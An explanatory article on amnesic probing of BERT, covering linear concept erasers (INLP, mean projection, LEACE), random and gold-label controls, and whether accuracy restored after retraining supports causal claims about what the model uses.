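# Can Restoring Gold Labels Show That a Model Used the Information Removed From Its Representation?

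## Why do researchers remove information from a model and then put it back?

Amnesic probing tests whether a neural network uses a given piece of information when it does its task. The researcher deletes the information from the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer, lets the network finish, and measures how much worse its answers become. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the technique for language models, along with a check called the selectivity control. In this check, the researcher supplies the deleted information again as correct labels, retrains the last part of the network, and sees whether performance returns. The meaning of a recovery depends on how the network, the deletion and the restoration work.

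### A model that fills in blanks

Most of the experiments use BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it by choosing 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, hiding most of those, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. One example sentence, from *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), is "the boy with the keys ___ the door".

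BERT turns each position in this sentence, including the blank, into a list of numbers, and revises the lists layer by layer. The smaller standard version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per list. The list for one position at one layer is that position's representation (or embedding), which we can picture as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. After the last layer, the representation of the blank goes to the head, the part of the model that assigns a probability to each of about 30,000 vocabulary entries. In its simplest form, a head stores one vector per vocabulary entry, takes the dot product of each vector with the representation, and converts these scores into probabilities. If "locks" scores higher than "lock", BERT has made the verb agree with its subject. BERT chose the correct verb form in 98.62% of Canby and colleagues' test sentences.

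A property is a labelled feature of the input that may or may not matter to this task. One property is the missing word's part of speech, which here is verb. Another is the number of its subject, "boy", which is singular. A property's gold label is its correct value, taken from human annotation rather than from the model.

### Readable is not the same as used

Researchers usually look for a property inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's representation. Canby and colleagues trained probes on BERT's final representation of the blank. One probe recovered the number of the subject ("boy") with 99.4% accuracy, and another recovered the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys") with 88.4% accuracy. The two numbers were independent in the probes' training sentences, so the second probe was not just detecting the number of "boy".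 In English grammar, the number of "keys" does not affect the form of the verb. The vector from which BERT predicts the verb therefore contains information that should not affect the prediction, but the probe's accuracy does not show whether the prediction head responds to it anyway.

A head could ignore information that a probe finds. Suppose a representation had only two coordinates, and the head chose between "locks" and "lock" using only the first. The second could encode whether "keys" is singular or plural. A probe learns its own weights, so it could read the second coordinate perfectly, even though changing that coordinate would never change the head's choice. BERT's head has 30,000 stored vectors in 768 dimensions, so every direction probably has some effect on its scores. But a probe could still find information in a direction that hardly ever changes which word scores highest.

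Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created this situation deliberately. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the trained models for tense on other sentences. For one architecture, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the same architecture was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the researchers used random word vectors instead, the accuracy of a probe on the same architecture fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

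Newer language models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe on a model's final-layer vectors from trials in which the model picked the wrong candidate out of about fifty.

In 73.9% of the trials where the model chose wrongly, the probe recovered the right answer from the vector. The model had not used that information enough to choose correctly.

### The argument from amnesia

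Elazar and colleagues address this problem by experimenting on the model itself. They reason that if a model uses a property for a task, removing that property should make the model worse at the task. If removal changes little, the property was probably not important to how the model does the task.

In symbols, BERT's layers turn an input *x* into a representation *h*, and the head *c* turns *h* into a prediction *c*(*h*). An eraser *g* is a transformation meant to remove the property from *h*. The experimenter feeds *g*(*h*) to the same head, with its weights frozen, and compares:

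amnesic drop = accuracy of *c*(*h*) − accuracy of *c*(*g*(*h*))

BERT correctly predicted 56.98% of hidden words. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech (twelve classes such as noun, verb and determiner) from its representations, it predicted 33.28%. Some predictions changed from words such as "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Accuracy on determiners fell from 82.29% to 16.64%, while accuracy on nouns, where knowing the class narrows the choice much less, fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85.5% accuracy, but erasing that information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than one point.

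This reasoning has a gap, though. If removing a property hurts any model that uses it, we can infer from a lack of harm that a model doesn't use the property. To infer from harm that the model does use it, we must also assume that nothing else about the edit could have caused the harm, and there are two good reasons to doubt that.

One reason is that any edit may do damage. The head learned to work with the vectors that BERT produces, and an edited vector may resemble none of them. Canby and colleagues point out that English has no nouns without number, so no sentence corresponds to a representation of "the boy" with number deleted. The other reason is that properties are correlated. The position of a word in a sentence correlates with its grammatical function, so erasing function may also remove some information about position. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*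 (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a program that screens job applications. Erasing gender can damage the prediction of profession because some professions are strongly associated with gender.

Elazar and colleagues added a control for each doubt. The information control removes the same number of directions from the representation, but picks them at random. They had deleted 240 directions to remove coarse part of speech, and BERT fell to 33.28%. Deleting 240 random directions left it at 54.55%, so losing that many dimensions explains little of the fall. If random deletion had done as much harm as targeted deletion, they would have concluded that there was no evidence that the model used the information.

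The selectivity control tests whether the loss of correlated properties contributed to the damage. Elazar and colleagues attach the gold label to each edited vector (in the example, a code meaning "verb" for the blank) and retrain the head to use the two together. If accuracy returns, they infer that losing the labeled property is enough to explain the damage. If it does not, the eraser must have removed something that the label cannot replace.

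*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) describes the full procedure as a sequence of four tests. They check whether the representation contains the property, whether removing it lowers performance, whether performance falls more than it does after random removal, and whether restoring the gold labels brings performance back close to the original.

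### How to delete a property

The erasers in these experiments are linear, meaning that they multiply the representation by a fixed matrix and sometimes add a constant vector. An eraser's kernel is the set of directions it deletes, and its range is the subspace that contains all its outputs. Two erasers can have the same kernel but different ranges. A shadow works similarly if the sun's rays run along the kernel and the ground is the range, because tilting the ground changes the shadow without changing the direction of the rays.

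The goal of linear erasure is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defined this in terms of accuracy, while *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) used loss, the penalty that a classifier minimises in training, and required that no linear predictor beat the best constant one on any convex loss. *LEACE* proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every vector were replaced by its class mean. If all the means are equal, the predictor then receives the same input every time and can do no better than a constant. The class means are equal exactly when the representation and the labels have zero covariance, so a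 linear eraser achieves guardedness when its kernel contains every direction in which the two covary.

Belrose and colleagues' example of four points in a plane shows how the erasers differ. Suppose the label is the grammatical number of the subject, singular (+1) or plural (−1). The horizontal coordinate holds an unrelated feature, such as whether the text is formal (+1) or informal (−1), and the vertical coordinate holds the sum of that feature and the label. A linear probe can read the label perfectly by subtracting the horizontal coordinate from the vertical one.

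| Subject | Original point | After one round of INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, formal | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plural, formal | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Singular, informal | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Plural, informal | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

**INLP** (iterative nullspace projection) is the eraser that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed and that the first amnesic probing experiments used. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then flattens the data along the direction the classifier relies on. It repeats this with a new classifier each time until none does appreciably better than guessing. Their usual classifier, a support vector machine, places its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the classes. For the four points, that boundary is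 the rising diagonal, and INLP projects each point perpendicularly onto it. The class means still differ after this, and a new classifier can get three of the four points right. A second round therefore flattens the diagonal as well, which moves all four points to the origin. This removes number, but it also removes formality, which had nothing to do with number. In 768 dimensions, repeated flattening also removes unrelated information, but only part of it.

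**Mean projection** (MP), described in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), deletes the direction of the difference between two class means. In the example, the means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so MP deletes the vertical coordinate. Each singular point then coincides with its plural partner, and the formality information remains. A property with *n* classes needs *n* − 1 such projections.

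In this example, **LEACE** (least-squares concept erasure) has the same kernel as mean projection but a different range. It also deletes the vertical direction, but then fills the vertical coordinate with the best linear guess from what remains, so the outputs lie on the diagonal instead of the horizontal axis. Their average squared distance from the original points is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection. In general, LEACE rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, deletes the directions that correlate with the property, and undoes the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear eraser that achieves guardedness changes the representations less by this measure.

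The choice of range matters to a frozen head because its weights can't adjust to the projection, as a retrained head's can. If a frozen head uses only the vertical coordinate, mean projection always gives it zero, whereas LEACE gives it 1 or −1 depending on formality. Holstege and colleagues proved that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions if a linear head is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and has a unique best fit. An amnesic drop can therefore depend on a choice that makes no difference after retraining.

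Guardedness is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. If the two classes have equal means, a linear classifier cannot achieve a better loss by using the representation, but it can sometimes achieve better accuracy. Suppose nine singular examples lie at 1 on a line and one lies at −9, while nine plural examples lie at −1 and one lies at 9. Both means are zero, so the data meet Belrose and colleagues' definition, but a cut at zero classifies 90% of the examples correctly. This is why Belrose and colleagues could prove that mean projection achieves guardedness even though Haghighatkhah and colleagues warned that outliers can make it fail. Guardedness also does not limit nonlinear classifiers. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with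 85.0% accuracy.

### Two meanings of selectivity

The word "selectivity" already had another meaning in this field before amnesic probing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself and so reveal little about the representation. They built control tasks that give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same in every context. "Keys", for example, might get label 17 wherever it occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task.

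On vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference between the two scores, 26.0, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second is much better at memorising random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still defines selectivity in this way. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, has to keep a single label in the control task, so the task looks little like real language.

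Elazar and colleagues' control tests the selectivity of an eraser, meaning whether it removes the target property and leaves the rest alone. This is different from probe selectivity, which describes the probe itself. A probe can score well on selectivity even when the eraser built from it does badly.

Elazar and colleagues considered using Hewitt and Liang's control task for amnesic probing but decided against it. A classifier solves that task by recognising words, so an eraser built from such classifiers deletes information about word identity. BERT is trained to predict missing words, so this erasure would damage that ability directly. It would also remove much information that correlates with part of speech. A large drop in word prediction would therefore not count against the finding for part of speech. When they ran the comparison anyway, erasing the control-task directions hurt word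 prediction less than erasing the linguistic properties did, but more than erasing random directions.

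## How is the gold-label control carried out, and what did it first show?

In a talk at Google Research in February 2021, Elazar and colleagues summarized the selectivity control in one line of a slide as adding back the "real" features and retraining. That summary omits details, some of which limit what a recovery can mean.

They ran the control on the smaller standard BERT in two settings. In the masked setting, BERT predicts a word that it cannot see, which is most of what it did in training. In the unmasked setting, BERT names a word that is visible in the sentence. It can do this partly because Devlin and colleagues left 10% of the words chosen for prediction unchanged in the training text and still had the model predict them. Naming visible words is much easier, and BERT gets 94.12% of them right, compared with 56.98% of hidden words. Researchers who train probes mostly use unmasked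 representations, so a result from the masked setting alone would have been hard to compare with theirs.

Three of the properties they tested matter here. Coarse part of speech has 12 tags, while fine part of speech has 45, enough to distinguish "locks" from "lock". Named-entity labels have 19 values and mark whether a word is part of the name of a person, place, organisation and so on.

### Erasing the property

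To build the eraser, Elazar and colleagues took 100,000 random words from annotated English text and collected BERT's final representation of each one together with its gold label. For coarse part of speech, each round of INLP trains a linear classifier with twelve weight vectors, one per tag, which we can stack as the rows of a matrix *W*. From *W*, Ravfogel and colleagues construct a projection *P* such that

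*W*(*Ph*) = 0 for every representation *h*.

The classifier scores the tags by multiplying its weights with the representation, so after the projection it gives every word the same scores.

Elazar and colleagues stopped removing directions when the newest classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common tag, which is right 31.76% of the time for coarse part of speech. For that property, they removed 264 directions over 22 rounds in the unmasked setting and 240 over 20 rounds in the masked setting. Fine part of speech needed fewer rounds (13 unmasked and 15 masked), but each round removed 45 directions, so the totals were 585 and 675 out of BERT's 768. For named entities, the totals were only 133 and 95.

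These counts overstate how many dimensions are lost, because the weight vectors from one round can be combinations of each other. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the masked experiment for coarse part of speech, deleting 240 directions removed 210 independent dimensions from the data. For fine part of speech, deleting 900 directions removed only 440 independent dimensions and left about 320.

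The erasure is done at the last layer, so the edited vector goes straight to the head and no later layer can rebuild what was removed. BERT can partly rebuild information erased at earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers in the unmasked setting, probes on the later layers still came within 5.72 to 12.69 points of their usual accuracy. A linear eraser also suits the last layer because, as Elazar and colleagues noted in their talk, only a matrix multiplication follows.

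They considered adversarial training as an alternative to INLP. Adversarial training teaches the network to produce representations from which a classifier can't predict the property. But this changes the network itself, and they wanted to study BERT as it was.

### Building a head that can take the labels

The projection flattens the representation, but the erased vector still has 768 numbers. Elazar and colleagues give each value of the property a vector of 32 random numbers, so all verbs share one vector, all nouns share another, and so on. They append the correct label vector to each erased representation, which then has 800 numbers.

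BERT's own head cannot take this longer vector because it stores only 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. They therefore add 32 random numbers to each entry and keep the original 768 as a starting point, which makes learning easier. With about 30,000 entries, this adds close to a million numbers to the head, compared with 384 for the twelve label vectors. They then train the label vectors and the head on word prediction until the results stop improving, while the rest of BERT stays frozen.

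We can write the score that the new head gives to a word as

logit(*w*) = *u*<sub>w</sub> · *r*(*h*) + *v*<sub>w</sub> · *e*(*z*)

Here *w* is a candidate word, and its logit is its score before the head converts the scores into probabilities. *h* is BERT's final representation, and *r*(*h*) is that representation after erasure, written *g*(*h*) in the notation for the amnesic drop. *u*<sub>w</sub> is the part of the head that multiplies *r*(*h*), and it starts from BERT's original 768 numbers for the word. *z* is the gold label, *e*(*z*) is the 32-number vector for that label, and *v*<sub>w</sub> holds the word's 32 new numbers.

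The second term depends only on the word and the label, so it works like a table with a bonus or penalty for each pair of word and label. For example, in "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the erased representation might give "and" a score of 2 and "locks" a score of 1, which makes "and" about 2.7 times as probable as "locks". If the head has learned to add 2 to "locks" and subtract 2 from "and" when the label is "verb", the score becomes 3 for "locks" and 0 for "and", which makes "locks" about 20 times as probable as "and".

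Thirty-two numbers per word are enough to produce any such table for 12 tags but not for 45, because the product of a 32-column matrix and a 32-row matrix has rank at most 32. This limit probably does little harm, since the head mostly has to favour words that can carry a tag over words that cannot.

More importantly, the bonus a label gives a word is the same in every sentence. The label "verb" adds the same amount to "locks" whether the subject is "boy" or "boys". If the eraser has removed the subject's number along with the part of speech, the coarse label cannot restore the number. The head could favor verbs for the blank but would still have trouble distinguishing "locks" from "lock". This difficulty is how the control is supposed to reveal that an eraser has removed too much.

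The head can get around this restriction, though, because its weights *u*<sub>w</sub> also change during training. It can learn to use whatever traces of the subject's number remain in *r*(*h*), including traces that the original head ignored. Refitting the last layer came from the work on INLP, in which Ravfogel and colleagues wanted classifiers that predict a person's profession without using gender. They erased gender from the network's vectors, froze the network, and retrained only its last layer to repair the damage to the profession predictions. They supplied no gender labels, since that would have defeated the purpose. Amnesic probing instead uses retraining to help measure what the edit destroyed.

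The extended head can also differ from BERT's head in more than size. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had to discard an intermediate component of the head and keep only a linear map to attach the labels. After INLP erased coarse part of speech in the unmasked setting, the full head scored 72.95%, but the stripped one scored 0.49% before retraining. If the comparison starts from 0.49%, the labels and retraining appear to repair far more damage than the erasure caused.

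### What the authors take the result to mean

If performance returns to its original level, Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence that the property they aimed to remove "is enough to account for the damage". They add that the eraser may still have removed unrelated properties, and that the model can make up for the damage once it has the labels. If performance does not fully recover, they conclude that the eraser removed more information than they intended.

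The remark in parentheses weakens the conclusion considerably. An unselective eraser can pass this control, even though they call it a control over selectivity. In the earlier example of four points in a plane, two rounds of INLP moved every point to the origin and so destroyed formality as well as grammatical number. If the task is only to choose between "locks" and "lock", a head that receives the gold label for number will do it perfectly, and the control will show a full recovery. The control would show the loss of formality only if the task also required formality, for instance if the model had to choose between "purchases" and "buys".

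A recovery therefore shows that the retrained head can reach the old accuracy with the labels and whatever the eraser left behind. It does not show that the eraser left everything else in place, or that the original head used the property. Elazar and colleagues do draw a conclusion similar to the latter from the control and the amnesic drop together, writing that part-of-speech and named-entity information are important for word prediction.

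Their discussion section is more cautious. They write that an ideal eraser would remove the abstract property completely and leave the rest of the representation intact. But they are not sure that BERT represents part of speech separately, since it may store many properties in an intertwined form. Even if it does, nobody knows how to find that separate representation reliably. INLP removes only what linear classifiers can detect, and those classifiers can rely on any feature that correlates with the gold label, whether because BERT encodes the property or because of a coincidence in the data. Elazar and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the removed information as an approximation of the property and to be careful with causal interpretations.

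This warning applies especially to the gold labels. The eraser removes a set of directions that correlate with part of speech in BERT's vectors. The experimenter then supplies part of speech as human annotators define it, without BERT's errors or anything else those directions held. Both are called part of speech, but the procedure does not ensure that the information supplied is the same as the information removed.

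They also decline to rank the properties by importance, because the size of the drop depends partly on how much of the representation is removed. The eraser for fine part of speech removes more than twice as many directions as the one for coarse part of speech.

### The 2021 results

The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly before any change, after random directions were removed, after the property was erased, and after gold labels were restored and the head was retrained.

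| Property | Setting | Intact | Random | Amnesic | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | Unmasked | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Fine part of speech | Unmasked | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Named entities | Unmasked | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Coarse part of speech | Masked | 56.98 | 54.55 | 33.28 | 66.49 |
| Fine part of speech | Masked | 56.98 | 24.69 | 6.01 | 59.51 |
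| Named entities | Masked | 57.71 | 56.88 | 48.39 | 60.35 |

The intact scores for named entities differ slightly because those labels come from a different collection of texts. Elazar and colleagues also tested syntactic dependency labels and phrase boundaries. Restoring the gold dependency labels did not fully restore accuracy. Erasing phrase boundaries hardly lowered BERT's accuracy, so there was little to restore.

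Coarse part of speech gives the clearest result. In the unmasked setting, erasing it lowers performance by 32.20 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowers it by 4.47. The gap is similar in the masked setting. With gold labels, the retrained head more than recovers the lost performance in both settings.

Accuracy falls most on determiners and other small classes of words. In the masked setting, it falls from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions and from 96.40% to 18.74% on particles, but only from 46.72% to 34.99% on verbs. Elazar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they erased only the distinction between one tag and all the others. Doing this for determiners lowered accuracy by 6.75 points, compared with 1.58 for verbs.

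Most of the accuracy that the gold labels restore probably comes from the same small word classes. A table of bonuses that raises the scores of "and", "or" and "but" whenever the label is "conjunction" would recover many correct answers using hardly any information from the rest of the sentence. Restored accuracy for each class would show whether this happened, but Elazar and colleagues report it only for all words together.

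In five of the six rows, the restored score is higher than the intact one. In the masked setting, coarse labels raise BERT's accuracy 9.51 points above its original level. Restoring only what was lost should not improve on the original score, so the gold label probably gives the head information that BERT's original vectors lacked. A linear probe finds the right coarse tag for 92.34% of visible words but only 84.40% of masked ones, while the gold annotation is correct for both. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the restored and intact scores are not entirely comparable, since the restored head has had extra training and extra information. They report that adding labels to intact vectors also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

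The excess also means that the model has not returned to its old behaviour. A head that gets 66.49% of the words right must differ from one that gets 56.98% right on at least 9.51% of them, and probably on many more. Elazar and colleagues could have checked this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two heads assign to the whole vocabulary and is zero if they are identical. In the masked setting, it was 3.36 after the erasure of coarse part of speech and 0.45 after random removal. They report no such figure for the restored head, so the control measures how often its answers are right, but not whether they are the same answers as before.

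For named entities, every change is smaller. Most words are not part of any name, so 86.09% of all words share a single label. Erasing the labels lowers the score by 10.86 points in the unmasked setting and 9.32 in the masked one, while random removal lowers it by 1.44 and 0.83. The restored scores are again slightly above the intact ones. By Elazar and colleagues' criteria, the result passes both controls, with far fewer directions deleted than for part of speech.

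The result for fine part of speech is harder to interpret. Erasing it leaves BERT almost unable to predict words, but removing random directions also does a lot of damage. In the unmasked setting, accuracy falls by 37.65 points after random removal and by 81.81 after targeted erasure. In the masked setting, the losses are 32.29 and 50.97 points, so random removal does 63% as much damage. Targeted erasure still does more harm, so the result passes the information control. But if deleting 675 arbitrary directions can remove over half of BERT's accuracy, the retrained head probably had to repair more than the loss of part-of-speech tags. It still reached 59.51%, which suggests that a head with new weights can compensate for a good deal of general damage.

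In the masked setting, the restored score for fine part of speech is 59.51%, which is 2.53 points above the intact 56.98%, yet Elazar and colleagues write that it does not fully recover. That description would fit the unmasked setting better, where the restored score of 92.68% is 1.44 points below the intact 94.12%, although there they single out only the dependency labels as not fully restored. The masked result meets their stated standard, a return to the original performance, but they may have had a stricter one in mind, such as the accuracy of intact vectors with the same labels attached.

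The repetition by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also suggests that the error is more likely to be in the sentence than in the table. With INLP and gold labels for fine part of speech, they obtained 63.97% in the masked setting and 92.23% in the unmasked one, compared with the same intact scores of 56.98% and 94.12%. For coarse part of speech, they obtained 64.63% and 96.56%, both above the intact scores.

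## Does restored accuracy measure what the causal claim is about?

Elazar and colleagues conclude from the amnesic drop and the recovery together that part of speech is important for word prediction. But BERT's own head produces the drop, while a head trained after the erasure produces the restored score. Whether the restored score supports a causal conclusion about BERT depends on which conclusion we want to draw.

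### Three claims

Suppose the property is the number of the subject in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". A full recovery might lead someone to any of these conclusions:

1. *Compensation*: a head that receives the gold labels can make up for the accuracy that the erasure cost.
2. *Dependence*: the output of BERT's original head depends on the subject's number as BERT's representation encodes it.
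3. *Counterfactual*: in this sentence, BERT would have preferred "lock" to "locks" if the representation had encoded a plural subject.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers who study the insides of models first state their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. They sort evidence using a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. The lowest rung is association (do A and B go together?), the middle one is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual (in this case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung cannot by itself establish a claim on a higher rung. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a higher rung than the method had reached.

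The compensation claim can be tested using only associations, even though the experiment includes an edit, because the erased vector is a fixed function of the original one. An experimenter could run BERT once, save its vectors with the gold labels and the correct words, and discard BERT's head, then use the saved records to train a new head and measure how well it does.

To test the dependence claim, an experimenter has to change the representation and pass it to the original head. The amnesic drop comes from an intervention of this kind, but it measures the effect of one particular edit, whereas the claim concerns the effect of the property. These effects are the same only if the edit changed nothing else that the head responds to. Joshi and colleagues warn that an effect may come from the way a researcher makes an edit, such as its strength or the source of the new values. Elazar and colleagues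 introduced their controls to address this problem, so restored accuracy would support the dependence claim if it showed that the edit changed nothing else the head responds to.

The counterfactual claim is about a single sentence, and an average over many sentences can hide changes in individual ones. If an erasure turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same although twenty outputs have changed. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps: infer from the observed case what to hold fixed, make the change, and compute the new outcome. Joshi and colleagues argue that when researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another, they usually carry out only the second step.

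Because BERT's weights are frozen, we can run the same sentence again with a different vector and see what BERT outputs. We would still have to infer which vector BERT would have had if the subject had been plural and everything else the same. Erasure doesn't supply that vector, because it aims at a representation with no number, and the claim is about one with a different number. Elazar and colleagues call their edited vectors counterfactual, but in terms of the ladder their comparison of average accuracies is an intervention.

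### The original head drops out of the calculation

To understand what restored accuracy estimates, we need to measure how much information a particular kind of predictor can extract. Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, is unsuitable because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, although it is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

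Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate V-information, where V stands for the set of predictors that we allow. They first define the uncertainty that remains about *Y* when the best predictor in the set knows *X*:

*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = inf<sub>f in V</sub> E[−log *f*(*Y* | *X*)]

The term −log *f*(*Y* | *X*) is a penalty. It is zero if the predictor *f* gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. E takes the average over all examples, and inf takes the lowest average that predictors in V can reach or approach. V-information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the predictors receive *X* instead of nothing:

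*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

The result depends on the set of predictors as well as on *X*. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes *Y* in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with *Y* even if a simple predictor can use little of it. Computation can also create V-information. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information but lets ordinary readers read the content.

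Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to predictors with two inputs. To measure how much a model's later layers add about part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals, they trained one probe on a context-free vector for the word and another on that vector joined to the later layer's representation. They then subtracted the first probe's performance from the second's. Ordinary probing of ELMo had suggested that information about coarse part of speech falls by 0.04 bits between the first and second contextual layers. When the probe on each layer also received the context-free vector, the fall was 0.02 bits.

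The selectivity control also joins two inputs, namely the erased vector *r*(*h*) and the gold label *z*, but its target is the missing word *y*. We can now write down the average penalty for the frozen head and for the best head that retraining could find:

frozen: E[−log *c*(*y* | *r*(*h*))]

restored: inf<sub>f in V</sub> E[−log *f*(*y* | *r*(*h*), *z*)]

The original head *c* appears in the first expression but not in the second. In the second, *f* ranges over every head of the permitted form, and the result depends only on how erased vectors, labels and words occur together. If we replaced all the weights in BERT's head with random numbers, the frozen penalty would change but the restored penalty would stay the same. Restored accuracy is the share of correct predictions from a head trained to minimise the restored penalty. It therefore estimates how well a new head can perform the task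 using the erased representation and the labels.

In practice, some influence of the original head can survive. Elazar and colleagues start the new head from BERT's stored vectors and train it on a limited amount of text. The head has around 24 million weights (30,000 vocabulary entries with 800 numbers each), so words that rarely occur in that text may keep scores close to their starting values. But because this influence comes from incomplete training, it would shrink with more text, and it doesn't measure how BERT's head used the property.

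Statisticians make the same distinction when they measure a variable's importance. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) distinguishes how much a given algorithm uses a variable from how much the variable could contribute to prediction in the population. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) defines the second quantity as the loss of the best predictor without the variable minus the loss of the best predictor with it. If a bank's formula for approving loans has no term for income or any proxy for it, the formula doesn't use income, however well income predicts repayment. Restored accuracy reflects how income relates to repayment in the bank's data, whereas the dependence claim is about whether the formula uses income.

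We can also split the recovery into two parts:

restored − amnesic = (retrained with labels − retrained without labels) + (retrained without labels − frozen)

All four scores are accuracies on erased representations. The first bracket is the contribution of the gold labels, and the second is that of retraining. Elazar and colleagues publish only the sum, so a reader can't tell how much of the recovery came from the labels.

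Both parts also tend to be positive, whatever the original head did. Xu and colleagues require every set V to let a predictor ignore its input, for example by setting some weights to zero. Extra labels therefore cannot worsen the best penalty a head can reach. Retraining cannot worsen it either, as long as V includes the original head. On new text, a head with so many weights could still do worse through overfitting, and accuracy need not follow the penalty exactly. Still, we should expect this procedure to recover some accuracy even before we know anything about what BERT uses.

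### Erasers that look the same after retraining

The theorem by Holstege and colleagues about erasers with the same kernel but different ranges shows how much retraining can conceal. It guarantees identical predictions after retraining under four assumptions:

- Both erasers are projections, so applying one twice has the same effect as applying it once.
- The head uses the vector only through its dot product with the weights, as linear and logistic regression do.
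- Training minimises a loss that depends only on these dot products and the correct answers, with no penalty on large weights.
- The loss has a unique minimum.

The proof is short. Suppose the first eraser sends two vectors to the same point. Their difference must then lie in its kernel. The second eraser has the same kernel, so it also sends the two vectors to a single point. This means that each output of the first eraser corresponds to exactly one output of the second, and the correspondence, which we can call *F*, is linear and invertible. If a head with weights *θ* works well after the first eraser, we can give the head after the second eraser the weights *F*<sup>−T</sup>*θ* (the inverse of *F*, transposed, applied to *θ*). Its dot products are then the same as before:

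(*Fx*) · (*F*<sup>−T</sup>*θ*) = *x* · *θ*

The same sets of predictions are therefore possible after either erasure. Training picks the best set in both cases, and there is only one best set, so the predictions agree. In the earlier shadow comparison, the retrained head learns to correct for the tilt of the ground.

This argument still holds when we add gold labels. If we attach the same label vector to both erased representations, we can apply *F* to the representation and leave the label unchanged. The best restored performance therefore depends on the eraser's kernel but not on its range.

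The theorem does not exactly cover Elazar and colleagues' head, which turns scores into probabilities over a vocabulary. Such a head has no unique best weights, because adding the same vector to every word's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the two erasers' sets of possible predictions still correspond, so the lowest loss a head can approach is the same for both. A penalty on large weights breaks this result, because the weights *F*<sup>−T</sup>*θ* may be larger than *θ*. When Holstege and colleagues made the penalty very small, the differences between the erasers they compared became indistinguishable from zero.

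They also report an experiment in which retraining repaired the damage without any labels. They trained BERT to identify which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography, then erased gender from its final representations. One of their erasers, SAL, is equivalent to mean projection when the erased property has two values.

| Representation | Accuracy, frozen head | Accuracy, retrained head |
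|---|---|---|
| Intact | 81.31 | 81.55 |
| After SAL | 78.35 | 81.47 |
| After LEACE | 81.07 | 81.62 |

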